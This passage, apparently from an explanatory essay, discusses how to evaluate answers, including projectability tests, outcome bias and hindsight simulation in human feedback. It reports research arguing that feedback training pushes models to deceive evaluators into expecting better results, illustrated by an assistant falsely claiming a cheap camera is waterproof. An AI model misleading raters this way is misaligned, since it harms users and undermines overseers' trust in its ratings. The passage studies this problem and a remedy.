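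An evaluator can apply the first two criteria just by reading carefully, and they would catch many poor answers, but a consistent fiction can satisfy both. The fourth can reintroduce the evaluator's bias, because experts disagree about which theories are established. A conservative and a liberal could each reject the other's account of the Cold War for conflicting with what they consider well-known facts about Soviet politics.

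Projectability is the most useful of the six because it lets an evaluator test an answer against observable facts. Suppose an answer claims that without smartphones, taxi companies would have faced much less competition, because ride-hailing depends on passengers having an app. This implies that ride-hailing should have grown more slowly where fewer people owned smartphones. If records from many cities show no such pattern after adjusting for income and other differences, the argument becomes less credible. If they do show it, the argument becomes more credible, although confounding could still explain the pattern. An evaluator could require every answer to include a few such predictions and grade them separately from the prose.

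### When hindsight improves feedback

Hiding outcomes from raters can also lead them to rate bad advice highly. Suppose a shopping assistant tells a customer that a cheap camera works underwater, and the customer gives the conversation five stars before using the camera. The camera then fails the first time the customer takes it underwater. A rating given after the failure would be much lower and more accurate, because the customer would know the assistant's claim was false.

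Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that ordinary training on human feedback encourages models to deceive evaluators into expecting better results than they will get, because evaluators rate an answer by the results they expect. They tested a remedy called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which evaluators see a plausible simulated outcome before rating the answer. In tests on shopping, restaurant and course advice, models trained this way served users better than models trained on immediate ratings.

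This is consistent with the research on outcome bias. The customer had not known whether the camera was waterproof, so its failure revealed something about the quality of the advice. Raters of the heart operation already knew the risk was 8%, so one death gave them no new information about it. Baron and Hershey's distinction therefore suggests showing outcomes when they reveal facts the adviser knew or should have known, but not when they reveal only luck.

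Simulation can also reduce the influence of luck. An evaluator who reads about one patient's death will probably rate the operation too harshly. Seeing 100 simulated patients, about eight of whom die, gives the evaluator a fair picture of the risk. To grade the claim that another action would have been better, the evaluator would also need simulated outcomes for that action. The grade would then depend on how well the simulator represents what would have happened to patients who did not have the operation.
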